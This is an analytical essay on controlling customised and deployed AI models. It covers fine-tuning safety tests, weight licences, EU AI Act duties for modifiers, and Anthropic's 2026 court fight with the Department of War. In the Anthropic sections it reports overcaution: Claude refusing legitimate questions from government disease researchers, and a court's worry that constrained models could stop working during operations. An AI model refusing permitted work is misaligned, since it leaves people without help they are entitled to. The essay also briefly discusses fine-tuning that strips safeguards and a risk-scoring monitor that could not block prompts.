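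These checks can reject harmless data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe for several models after accepting it for an older one. OpenAI's own moderation tool, which the customer had run at a very sensitive setting, flagged nothing in the file. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the file was clean, but customers can't fix a rejected file if they aren't told why it was rejected.

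Clean data doesn't guarantee a safe model, so both companies also test the resulting model before the customer can use it. OpenAI's tests cover 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and advice that breaks its policies. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it was.

A test like this can miss uncommon failures. Suppose a customised model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 200, and the developer tries 100 requests. The chance that it sees no dangerous answers at all is

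0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

The 13 categories also don't cover most of what could go wrong in a hospital. A model that has learned to write shorter letters might start leaving out drug allergies, an error that categories such as hate and violence don't cover. OpenAI advises customers to run tests for their own uses, and the software firm is better placed than OpenAI to know that allergies matter.

OpenAI is closing this service. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, according to its notice to customers. The remaining active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. They can keep using their customised models until OpenAI retires the underlying models. OpenAI therefore controls when each customised version stops working, so an unsafe one can't stay in use for ever.

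Customers who still want further training can go elsewhere. Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only company offering further training for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. As the intermediary, Microsoft now decides what counts as a safe result for those models. Other customers may switch to open-weight models, whose original developers can't test the result.

### Weights on the customer's own machines

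When a customer holds the weights under a contract, the developer at least knows who has them. Mistral AI, for example, marks each customer's copy, requires the customer to destroy it when the contract ends, and can audit some customers. But the customer can train the model further without telling anyone.

A developer could require the customer to rerun an agreed set of safety tests after each training run and share the results. An auditor could also compare a digital fingerprint of the customer's weights with that of the approved version. Changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint, so a match proves the file is unmodified. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not whether it was the model's writing style or its willingness to give dangerous advice. The customer could show the auditor an untouched copy while running a different one, so the auditor should also send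 test cases through the live product.

The threat of withdrawal is also weaker than with a hosted model. Suppose losing future versions and support would cost the software firm $300,000 instead of $2 million. If the firm has a 15% chance of being caught and cut off, its expected loss from breaking a rule is $45,000. Complying would still cost slightly more, at $50,000, even with the developer's ready-made checking tool.

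The contract can still provide for damages or an order to destroy the weights, but both depend on a court that has power over the customer. Companies that leased aircraft to Russian airlines had no such court when sanctions forced them to end the leases in 2022, and they could not recover many of their planes.

### Aircraft that stayed in Russia

In early 2022 Russian airlines were flying several hundred aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies. After Russia invaded Ukraine, EU sanctions required European lessors to end their leases by 28 March. The lessors sent termination notices and demanded their aircraft back. Russia restricted the export of aircraft and let airlines move them onto the Russian register. The lessors recovered some that were abroad, but most stayed in Russia.

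The lessors owned the aircraft and had a contractual right to repossess them. Russia had even joined the Cape Town Convention, a treaty meant to make repossession easier. But a lessor can't get an aircraft out of Moscow without the cooperation of people there. A shipowner faces a similar problem if the ship's next port is in a country whose courts won't help.

The lessors then claimed on their own insurance. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled for AerCap, the largest lessor, and several others. It found that Russia's restrictions had caused the loss and that the war-risk insurers had to pay. AerCap's award was just over $1 billion. Other claims ended in settlements, including some in which Russian insurers paid and the airlines kept the aircraft.

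The insurance protected the lessors' money but gave them no control over how the airlines maintained or flew the aircraft. A developer could perhaps insure itself against lost revenue if a customer kept its weights, but the payment would not help a patient who received a dangerous letter from the same model.

Western manufacturers stopped supplying spare parts that Russian airlines still needed. The airlines could get some parts through other countries, but this made flying the aircraft harder and more expensive. Unlike aircraft, a model's weights don't wear out. The customer may want a newer model in a year or two, but the old one will run exactly as it did on the first day.

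### Checking arms after delivery

The US government tries to keep track of exported weapons that it couldn't easily take back. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers arms that companies export under licence. Embassy staff check that the buyer is genuine and, after delivery, that the buyer received the arms. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers arms that the government itself supplies. For sensitive items such as Javelin missiles, officials record the serial numbers and return to count the items.

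Even this is difficult during a war. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1.0 billion, or 59%, of the $1.7 billion worth of such equipment sent to Ukraine. Officials therefore couldn't confirm on schedule where most of it was. Overdue inventories aren't evidence of theft, and American staff couldn't safely visit units at the front.

When a buyer wants something else from the United States, U.S. officials have more influence than the aircraft lessors did. A country that passes missiles to a third party may lose the next shipment, along with training and spare parts. A developer can similarly threaten to withhold its next model if that model is much better than the one its customer already holds.

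Inspectors can track missiles by serial number because a missile found in the right warehouse cannot also be somewhere else. Finding a model's weights on the right server does not show whether the customer has made another copy. Counting weapons is also a much better way to learn who holds them than how they have been used, so a model's developer would need evidence of its use as well.

### Licences that restrict use

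The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who holds a copy. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares the model to pass on the restrictions.

Meta's licences for its Llama models incorporate a usage policy that bans, among other things, using the models to harass people. They also require a company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Google's terms for its Gemma models require anyone who passes on a model, or a modified version of it, to give the recipient a copy of the agreement, as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) notes.

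Smaller developers can use a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), one of a family of licences with similar restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where developers can create one with ten compulsory restrictions and up to fifteen optional ones. Users created 308 customised licences in about 14 months, excluding obvious tests. More than half covered models, and nearly half covered source code. The most commonly chosen version allowed the licensed work to be used only for research.

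McDuff and colleagues also examined 1.7 million model listings on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1% of those licences restricted how people could use the model. Another 61.5% were ordinary open-source licences. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption of restrictive licences as growing, but their earlier research had put the share at over 20%. The number of restrictive licences may have grown more slowly than the number of permissive ones, or the two counts may have used different samples.

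The most popular models don't always mention restrictions either. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the model cards, which describe each model, for the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two models had a card, but only 106 (21.2%) referred to a usage policy. More popular models didn't have noticeably fuller safety documentation.

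Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the model cards nor the licences mentioned it. Most of the models came with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights to use and modify a work. Someone who read only the licence would reasonably conclude that Alibaba had set no limits on use. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence would often override the policy.

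### What is the developer licensing?

A software licence usually rests on copyright. The owner has the right to stop others from copying the program and agrees not to use that right against people who meet certain conditions, so someone who breaks a condition may be infringing copyright. In 2008 a US appeals court accepted this argument for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*.

It isn't clear that anyone owns a copyright in weights. Copyright generally requires a human author, and a computer calculates the weights during training. Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), add that even if a court found a human author, weights are probably functional objects that copyright doesn't protect. No court has settled the question, according to Chae and colleagues.

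If copyright doesn't cover a model's weights, the developer's licence may be only a contract. Suppose a modifier accepts the licence, trains the model on legal documents, and uploads the result without the licence's restrictions. A debt collector downloads it and uses it to threaten people. The developer could sue the modifier, who may be anonymous, but probably not the debt collector, who never agreed to the licence. If the developer held a copyright in the weights, it could argue that the debt collector never had permission to copy them.

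Even the first person to download a model may not have agreed to a separate usage policy. Chae and colleagues point out that US courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had proper notice of them. A developer can reduce this problem by making people accept the terms before they download the weights, but it can't make them do so on somebody else's website.

### How restrictions disappear

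A model's licence restrictions may be lost when others use it in their software, long before a court has to decide whether those restrictions are binding. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) linked models to the software projects that use them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In 35.5% of these links, the project dropped a restrictive term and used a more permissive licence. When the model had an AI-specific licence, the project kept that kind of licence in only 0.4% of links.

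*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) later traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application. AI-specific licences survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, though this was ten times the share in the earlier study. Permissive licences survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with a restrictive licence, 314 had dropped the model's licence.

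These figures probably overstate how often people broke the terms. An application's licence covers its own code, and a developer may release that code under permissive terms while leaving the model under its original licence. Some applications may contain no copy of the model and instead fetch it from Hugging Face, where the original licence still appears. Jewitt and colleagues tracked licence labels rather than legal duties. Only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face that declare their training data could form part of a full chain from training data to application.

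The missing labels still matter. Suppose StarCoder's licence forbids using the model for a certain kind of medical decision, and a software firm finds an application that is built on the model but carries a permissive label. The firm could break the rule without having seen it. A better label would help such a firm comply, but it would not stop a firm that intends to ignore the rule.

Most of the conflicts seem avoidable. In 86.4% of those in the 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues' program could suggest a licence compatible with everything the application used. Developers may have chosen permissive licences because those licences are familiar. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which covers two million models, found that licences also tend to become more permissive as people adapt one model from another. It attributes this to pressure towards openness that outweighs the fear of legal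 action.

### Has anyone enforced such a licence?

That fear may be weak for good reason, since there seems to be no reported judgment against anyone for using an open-weight model in a way its licence forbids.

Developers have used milder measures, such as copyright notices. In March 2023, after somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that helped people download them, and GitHub removed it. Websites have good reason to comply with such notices because they could become liable if they don't. The notice didn't test whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights, and it couldn't delete the copies that people already had.

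The owners of training data have had more success. In 2023 a Danish group representing rights holders forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books that had circulated with a permissive label. Authors also sued Anthropic over its use of pirated books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Jewitt and colleagues. The authors had an established copyright and a defendant that could pay, but a developer that finds its model being used in a scam may have neither.

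The developer first has to find the scam. Existing software can detect that an application uses a restricted model, but McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking whether users follow the restrictions "severely lacking". They suggest a public place to report violations, as well as hidden marks that would identify a model or its output. Those marks might show that a threatening letter came from a certain model, but a person would still have to find the letter and decide whether it broke the licence.

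### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

A law can bind people who modify a model even if they never accepted the developer's licence. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies such a model takes on those duties.

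A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the change makes a significant difference to how general, capable or risky the model is. As a guide, the European Commission looks at whether

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model.

It measures computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is

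FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Suppose the original model has 70 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴.

The software firm trains this model on 500,000 discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each, in three passes. This takes 1.5 billion tokens and about 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. The firm is far below the threshold and would need about 1.7 billion letters to reach it.

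If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed one:

| Original model | Threshold for the modifier |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model | One third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² |
| General-purpose model with "systemic risk" | One third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Models with systemic risk are, broadly, the most capable ones. For these models, the fixed figures can oddly set a lower threshold for a modifier that can't find out how much compute the developer used. If a developer used 10²⁶ FLOP to train such a model and told the modifier, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times what it would be if the modifier couldn't find out.

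A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document its changes, but not the whole original model. It also has to summarise the data it added and adopt a copyright policy for that data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified version counts as carrying it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission acknowledges that few modifiers currently reach the threshold.

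When a customer trains a model through the developer's own service, the Commission may treat the developer as the modifier, because the developer keeps control of the weights. The developer would then have a legal as well as a commercial reason to test the modified model.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it mostly starts by talking to companies about compliance, and those talks were expected to intensify after that date.

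The AI Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some duties, mainly on documentation. Under the guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if its licence allows only research or, like Meta's, requires extra permission above a certain number of users. But a developer may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights without losing the exemption, provided that the ban is proportionate and doesn't discriminate.

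### Should the law cover modifiers directly?

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of the danger when somebody weakens its safeguards. A company could use a third of the original computing to teach a model Finnish and add little risk, while a much smaller change could make another model more willing to help with serious crimes. The Commission's general test refers to risk, and the law firm DLA Piper, on its blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as requiring a case-by-case assessment. But the Commission's FAQ describes the one-third threshold as the point where a modifier becomes a provider, so most modifiers will assume that the rules don't apply to them.

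Regulating the modifier directly could close this gap. The original developer can't predict every modification, and Williams and colleagues warn that if the law covers only that developer, a regulator may be unable to step in when the developer's safeguards fail. The modifier is also the only party that knows what it changed. A regulator could require the modifier to test the new version for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents.

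Modifiers range from students to multinationals, and there are far too many for a regulator to check them all. If a safety assessment cost $10,000, a large company could easily afford it, but a student who had spent $200 on training a model to translate recipes would give up or ignore the rule. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to assess it properly, and someone who removes a model's safeguards to commit fraud is unlikely to comply with the rule at all.

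Governments could instead make the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications. The developer has more money and expertise than modifiers do, and there would be far fewer companies to supervise. But a developer that might be punished for what modifiers do has a reason to forbid modification, which would hurt hospitals and other users whose needs it doesn't understand. Governments could also issue voluntary guidance or clarify when an injured person can sue a modifier. Both would be cheaper than new duties, but probably not enough where the possible harm is very large.

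Williams and colleagues expect rules for the original developers to be necessary. They would add duties for modifiers only where a modifier could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This seems sensible, as long as the rules depend on what the modified model can do and not just on how much computing the change used. The student with the recipes could then ignore the rules, while a company that modified one of the most capable models would have to test the result.

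Duties like these would work best on companies that can be located and have a reputation to protect. When the modifier is anonymous, the developer's most important decision is whether to release the weights at all, because it can't reverse a release.

### The case for letting go

Supporters of open-weight models don't accept that a model necessarily becomes less safe when its developer loses control of it. The open-source movement holds that people should be free to run software for any purpose, study it, change it and share it. A licence that restricts use conflicts with the first of these freedoms, as McDuff and colleagues acknowledge.

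There are also practical arguments for releasing weights. Outside researchers can study a downloaded model without the developer's permission and publish results the developer would rather not see. They can also repeat each other's tests, because their copy won't change. A hospital that tests a downloaded model on 1,000 old cases knows that the same version will be running next month. If the developer hosts the model, the hospital depends on the developer not to change or retire the version it tested.

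A hospital with its own copy is also less dependent on one supplier. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice before it changed its mind, but no supplier can switch off a model that runs on the hospital's own computers. The hospital can protect patients' privacy by keeping their records in the building rather than letting another company store them.

The operator can also apply safeguards that suit its work. A hospital knows which drugs are dangerous together and could block any letter that recommends both. A general filter from the developer probably wouldn't catch such a letter. Several important safeguards, including a nurse's review and a speed limit in a robot's controller, don't depend on the developer having the weights.

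These arguments are convincing for a hospital that has competent staff and wants to protect its patients. They're less convincing for a small clinic with nobody to maintain the filters, and they don't apply to a fraudster, who will leave the filters out. Outside scrutiny has a similar limit. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model and the developer publishes a correction, people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old version.

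The disagreement therefore depends a lot on what the model can do. If the worst a fraudster could do with it is write slightly better spam, the benefits to thousands of honest operators probably justify releasing it. If it could help someone carry out a major cyberattack, the harm from a single bad user could outweigh those benefits.

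## What happens when the customer refuses the developer's terms?

A hospital that rejects an AI developer's usage policy can buy another model or do without one. The US Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, could also penalize the developer. When Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on the use of Claude, the department declared the company a supply chain risk and barred contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

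### From a contract to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which no person makes the decision to attack.

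The department didn't treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another of the department's platforms. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put the words "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a department-wide rule.

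Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

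Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. On 3 March he made formal designations under two laws, and the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, as National Law Review reports.

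### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, because Congress had assigned one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts? | Sabotage or subversion | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
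| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the appeals court's majority |
| Who ruled, and when? | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that Anthropic didn't meet the first definition. The department had originally argued that the company could access Claude through a back door after delivery, but it dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press.

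Lin concluded that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. Her main evidence was that the government's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security. Immediately after it, the department was still pursuing a contract and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

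The judge also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing before punishing it, and she blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors. But she accepted that the department could choose whichever AI vendor it liked. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### Training as "manipulation"

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that FASCSA covers more than the statute Lin had interpreted, but they didn't say that she had misread that statute.

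The argument depends on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks, regardless of its reasons. Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports, but considered the manipulation a "certainty" and not just a risk.

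The Secretary has to show a danger to national security as well as manipulation. The majority found this danger in the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A defence system that relied on Claude might then "fail to engage".

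The majority relied on two incidents, but neither is strong evidence about the model soldiers were using. In the first, Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. This appears to be the 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin also discussed. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

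The second incident was a disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court's evidence was that Anthropic had asserted that an operation would violate its terms. But Amodei said publicly in February that the company had never objected to particular operations.

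Neither side disputed before Lin that the usage policy for the department was purely contractual and that Anthropic couldn't enforce it by technical means. Katsas, however, thought Anthropic could enforce it through training. Both views can be partly right. Anthropic could train the next version of Claude to refuse requests that were plainly about tracking Americans, but it couldn't make the model recognise every such request, because an analyst can ask for a list of addresses without explaining its purpose.

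The department had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The court still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The point about updates is weak if the government had to approve each one, as Anthropic maintained, but the point about training is harder to answer because a buyer can't remove a trained refusal by declining an update.

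Anthropic's constitutional claims also failed. The majority thought the department had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its advocacy. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from largely the same events. The department hadn't given the advance notice that FASCSA requires, but the majority called this harmless because a hearing wouldn't have changed the Secretary's mind. This test is uncomfortable because the right to a hearing protects a supplier less when an official is more determined to punish it.

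### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress had written FASCSA to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", MeriTalk reports.

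The disagreement is partly about what "manipulate" means. In the statute's list, the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so one can reasonably infer that Congress meant hostile manipulation. If it means only "control", it covers almost everything a software company does. A firm that makes its mapping program reject coordinates outside the United States would be manipulating it. The majority could answer that the Secretary would still have to show that this endangered national security and that no milder measure would work. But courts defer heavily to the government on those questions, so the definition may be the only firm limit. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest a narrower purpose.

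On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with all its active judges (en banc). It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

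The petition was still pending on 20 November, and no decision seems to have been reported since. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, but the close vote and the conflict with Lin's result also make a rehearing more likely.

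Anthropic entered December 2026 with one designation struck down and the other in force. The surviving one is narrower than Hegseth's original ban. According to a summary for contractors on Mondaq, it covers only products a contractor uses to perform a covered contract. A company that builds radar could still use Claude in a separate commercial business, but it should be ready to document the separation. Contractors also have no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Steptoe found that, as of mid-October, the department hadn't posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

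### Should a supplier have a veto?

The department can make its case without wanting to do anything sinister. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and voters can remove the people in charge, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If a company can forbid a lawful operation, its executives are making a public decision for which the public can't hold them to account. The company could also change its mind. An officer planning an operation needs to know in advance that the equipment will work, and can't stop to settle with a supplier what "mass surveillance" means.

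The problem also extends to the supply chain. If 40 contractors built Claude into their products, the department would depend on Anthropic's restrictions in 40 systems, including some it hadn't known contained Claude. Ending its own contract with Anthropic wouldn't remove those restrictions. This is the best argument for a rule that also covers contractors.

Anthropic's case is strongest on reliability. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, and Amodei told the department that the restrictions arose from the company's knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A model that could tell fighters from civilians 99% of the time would still make about 50 mistakes in 5,000 decisions, and without a person checking, any of them could kill someone. A manufacturer that knew its gunsight was this unreliable would be right to refuse to certify it for that use, even if the use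 was lawful.

Surveillance is a more political question. Amodei argued that existing law wasn't written to address some of what AI makes possible. An agency may lawfully buy location records and read public posts. An analyst combining them by hand might follow 20 people, but with a model the agency might follow millions without breaking the law. It is up to Congress to decide whether that should be legal, but a company can decline to take part without Congress's permission. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

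That offer answers much of the complaint about a veto. Anthropic could keep its own model out of an operation, but it couldn't stop the operation if the department had a substitute. Even Lin accepted that the department could refuse to buy. The judges disagree about whether it may also use a security law against a supplier that says no.

In shipping, arbitrators can decide whether a master had a good safety reason for refusing an order, as they did in *The Hill Harmony*. An independent body could similarly have examined whether Claude was reliable enough to control weapons. The original disagreement was largely about that question, but neither court had to answer it.

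Public accounts also conflict on what Anthropic refused. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that the company's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. Anthropic's ordinary policy does ban weapons development, but RedState's account of the ruling lists it among the uses Anthropic had permitted the department.

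### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It described the terms and published some of the wording, but not the whole contract. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI named three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no automating high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval.

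OpenAI relies more on how it delivers its models than on these promises. The models run only in the cloud, so the department doesn't get a copy to install in a drone. OpenAI operates its own safety filters and decides when to update them. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part in the work, so they could notice a prohibited use. Anthropic had no comparable view of how Claude Gov was used.

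Critics focused on the wording of the published weapons clause, which applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department can rewrite its own policy, and its current directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgement but does not ban such weapons. Running a model in the cloud doesn't prevent its use in autonomous weapons either, because a remote model could choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon.

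The original surveillance clause relied heavily on existing law, which lets agencies buy a lot of personal data from brokers. After complaints, OpenAI announced in early March that the two sides had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. Critics replied that the word "intentional" could exempt information the government collects while looking for something else. Without the full contract, outsiders can't tell how the clauses affect one another.

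The D.C. Circuit's later reasoning could also apply to this agreement, because OpenAI's filters control how its model functions and could block a request in the middle of an operation. The difference from Anthropic's case is that the department accepted the filters. A future Secretary who disliked them could make the same argument against OpenAI that Hegseth made against Anthropic.

### Exceptions for governments

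Both developers' general policies allow for deals like these. Anthropic's policy lets it tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. It tailored the department's rules this way, for example, and could therefore permit offensive cyber operations for the military while banning them for everyone else.

OpenAI's October 2025 policy banned use for national security or intelligence purposes unless OpenAI had reviewed and approved it. The two approaches can produce the same result, because each developer decides case by case which governments to trust with which uses. Neither policy requires the developer to publish the exceptions it grants, so a citizen who reads that a developer bans a use can't be sure that the ban applies to their own government.

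### Finding out through an intermediary

Anthropic mostly supplied the department indirectly. Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments, has offered Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies since late 2024, using AWS's computers. News outlets reported that the military used Claude through Palantir in the Maduro operation.

Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitor couldn't block anything, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Only the customer and its partners might therefore have access to the evidence of a breach.

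That leaves a developer with what its partner tells it, what the customer tells it, and the news. From these sources, it is much more likely to learn that its model refused a request than that someone misused the model. When Claude wouldn't answer the disease researchers, somebody had a reason to complain, and Anthropic could fix the problem. An office that used Claude to monitor Americans would have no reason to tell Anthropic, and Palantir would risk its relationship with a major customer by reporting a breach.

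The department fought hard over terms Anthropic could barely enforce, probably in part because contractors might follow them anyway. A company that had promised to follow Anthropic's policy might, on its lawyers' advice, refuse to build a prohibited feature even if nobody would ever find out. The department also had to think about the next model, which Anthropic could train to be less cooperative.

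To get better information, a developer could ask for an auditor with a security clearance, or for the intermediary to report the number of high-risk prompts without revealing their contents. A military customer would resist both, but OpenAI's use of cleared staff suggests that such a customer will accept some outside involvement when it likes the rest of the deal.

### What decides bargaining power

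The Defense Department had alternatives to Anthropic, just as Cursor had alternatives to OpenAI when OpenAI threatened to cut it off. Hegseth told Anthropic this in February, and the department's agreement with OpenAI soon confirmed it.

But a substitute takes time to install. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic argued in court that the department was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If Anthropic had stopped supplying Claude after the 30 days' notice in its standard commercial terms, the department could have gone without a replacement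 for 150 days. Anthropic gave up most of this leverage by offering an orderly handover.

The customer's legal powers mattered more than the loss of its agreement. By refusing to change that agreement, Anthropic risked losing at most $200 million from the department itself. But the company presented evidence that the designations could lead other customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. No hospital or software company can threaten a supplier's business with other customers in this way.

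Courts can limit such powers, but they may act too slowly to help in a negotiation. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, describing what was at stake for Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Lin's ruling came almost six months after the designations. Anthropic could afford to wait, and it still went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A start-up that earned most of its revenue from defence contractors might have had to sign within weeks.

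Anthropic would have been in a stronger position if every leading developer had insisted on the same two restrictions. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities, and OpenAI had already signed a contract with the department. Competing developers also risk breaking competition law if they agree with each other to refuse a customer. If Congress wrote the restrictions into law, the department couldn't avoid them by changing supplier, and a developer wouldn't lose the contract by insisting on them.

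## Does imposing standards make the developer liable for what operators do?

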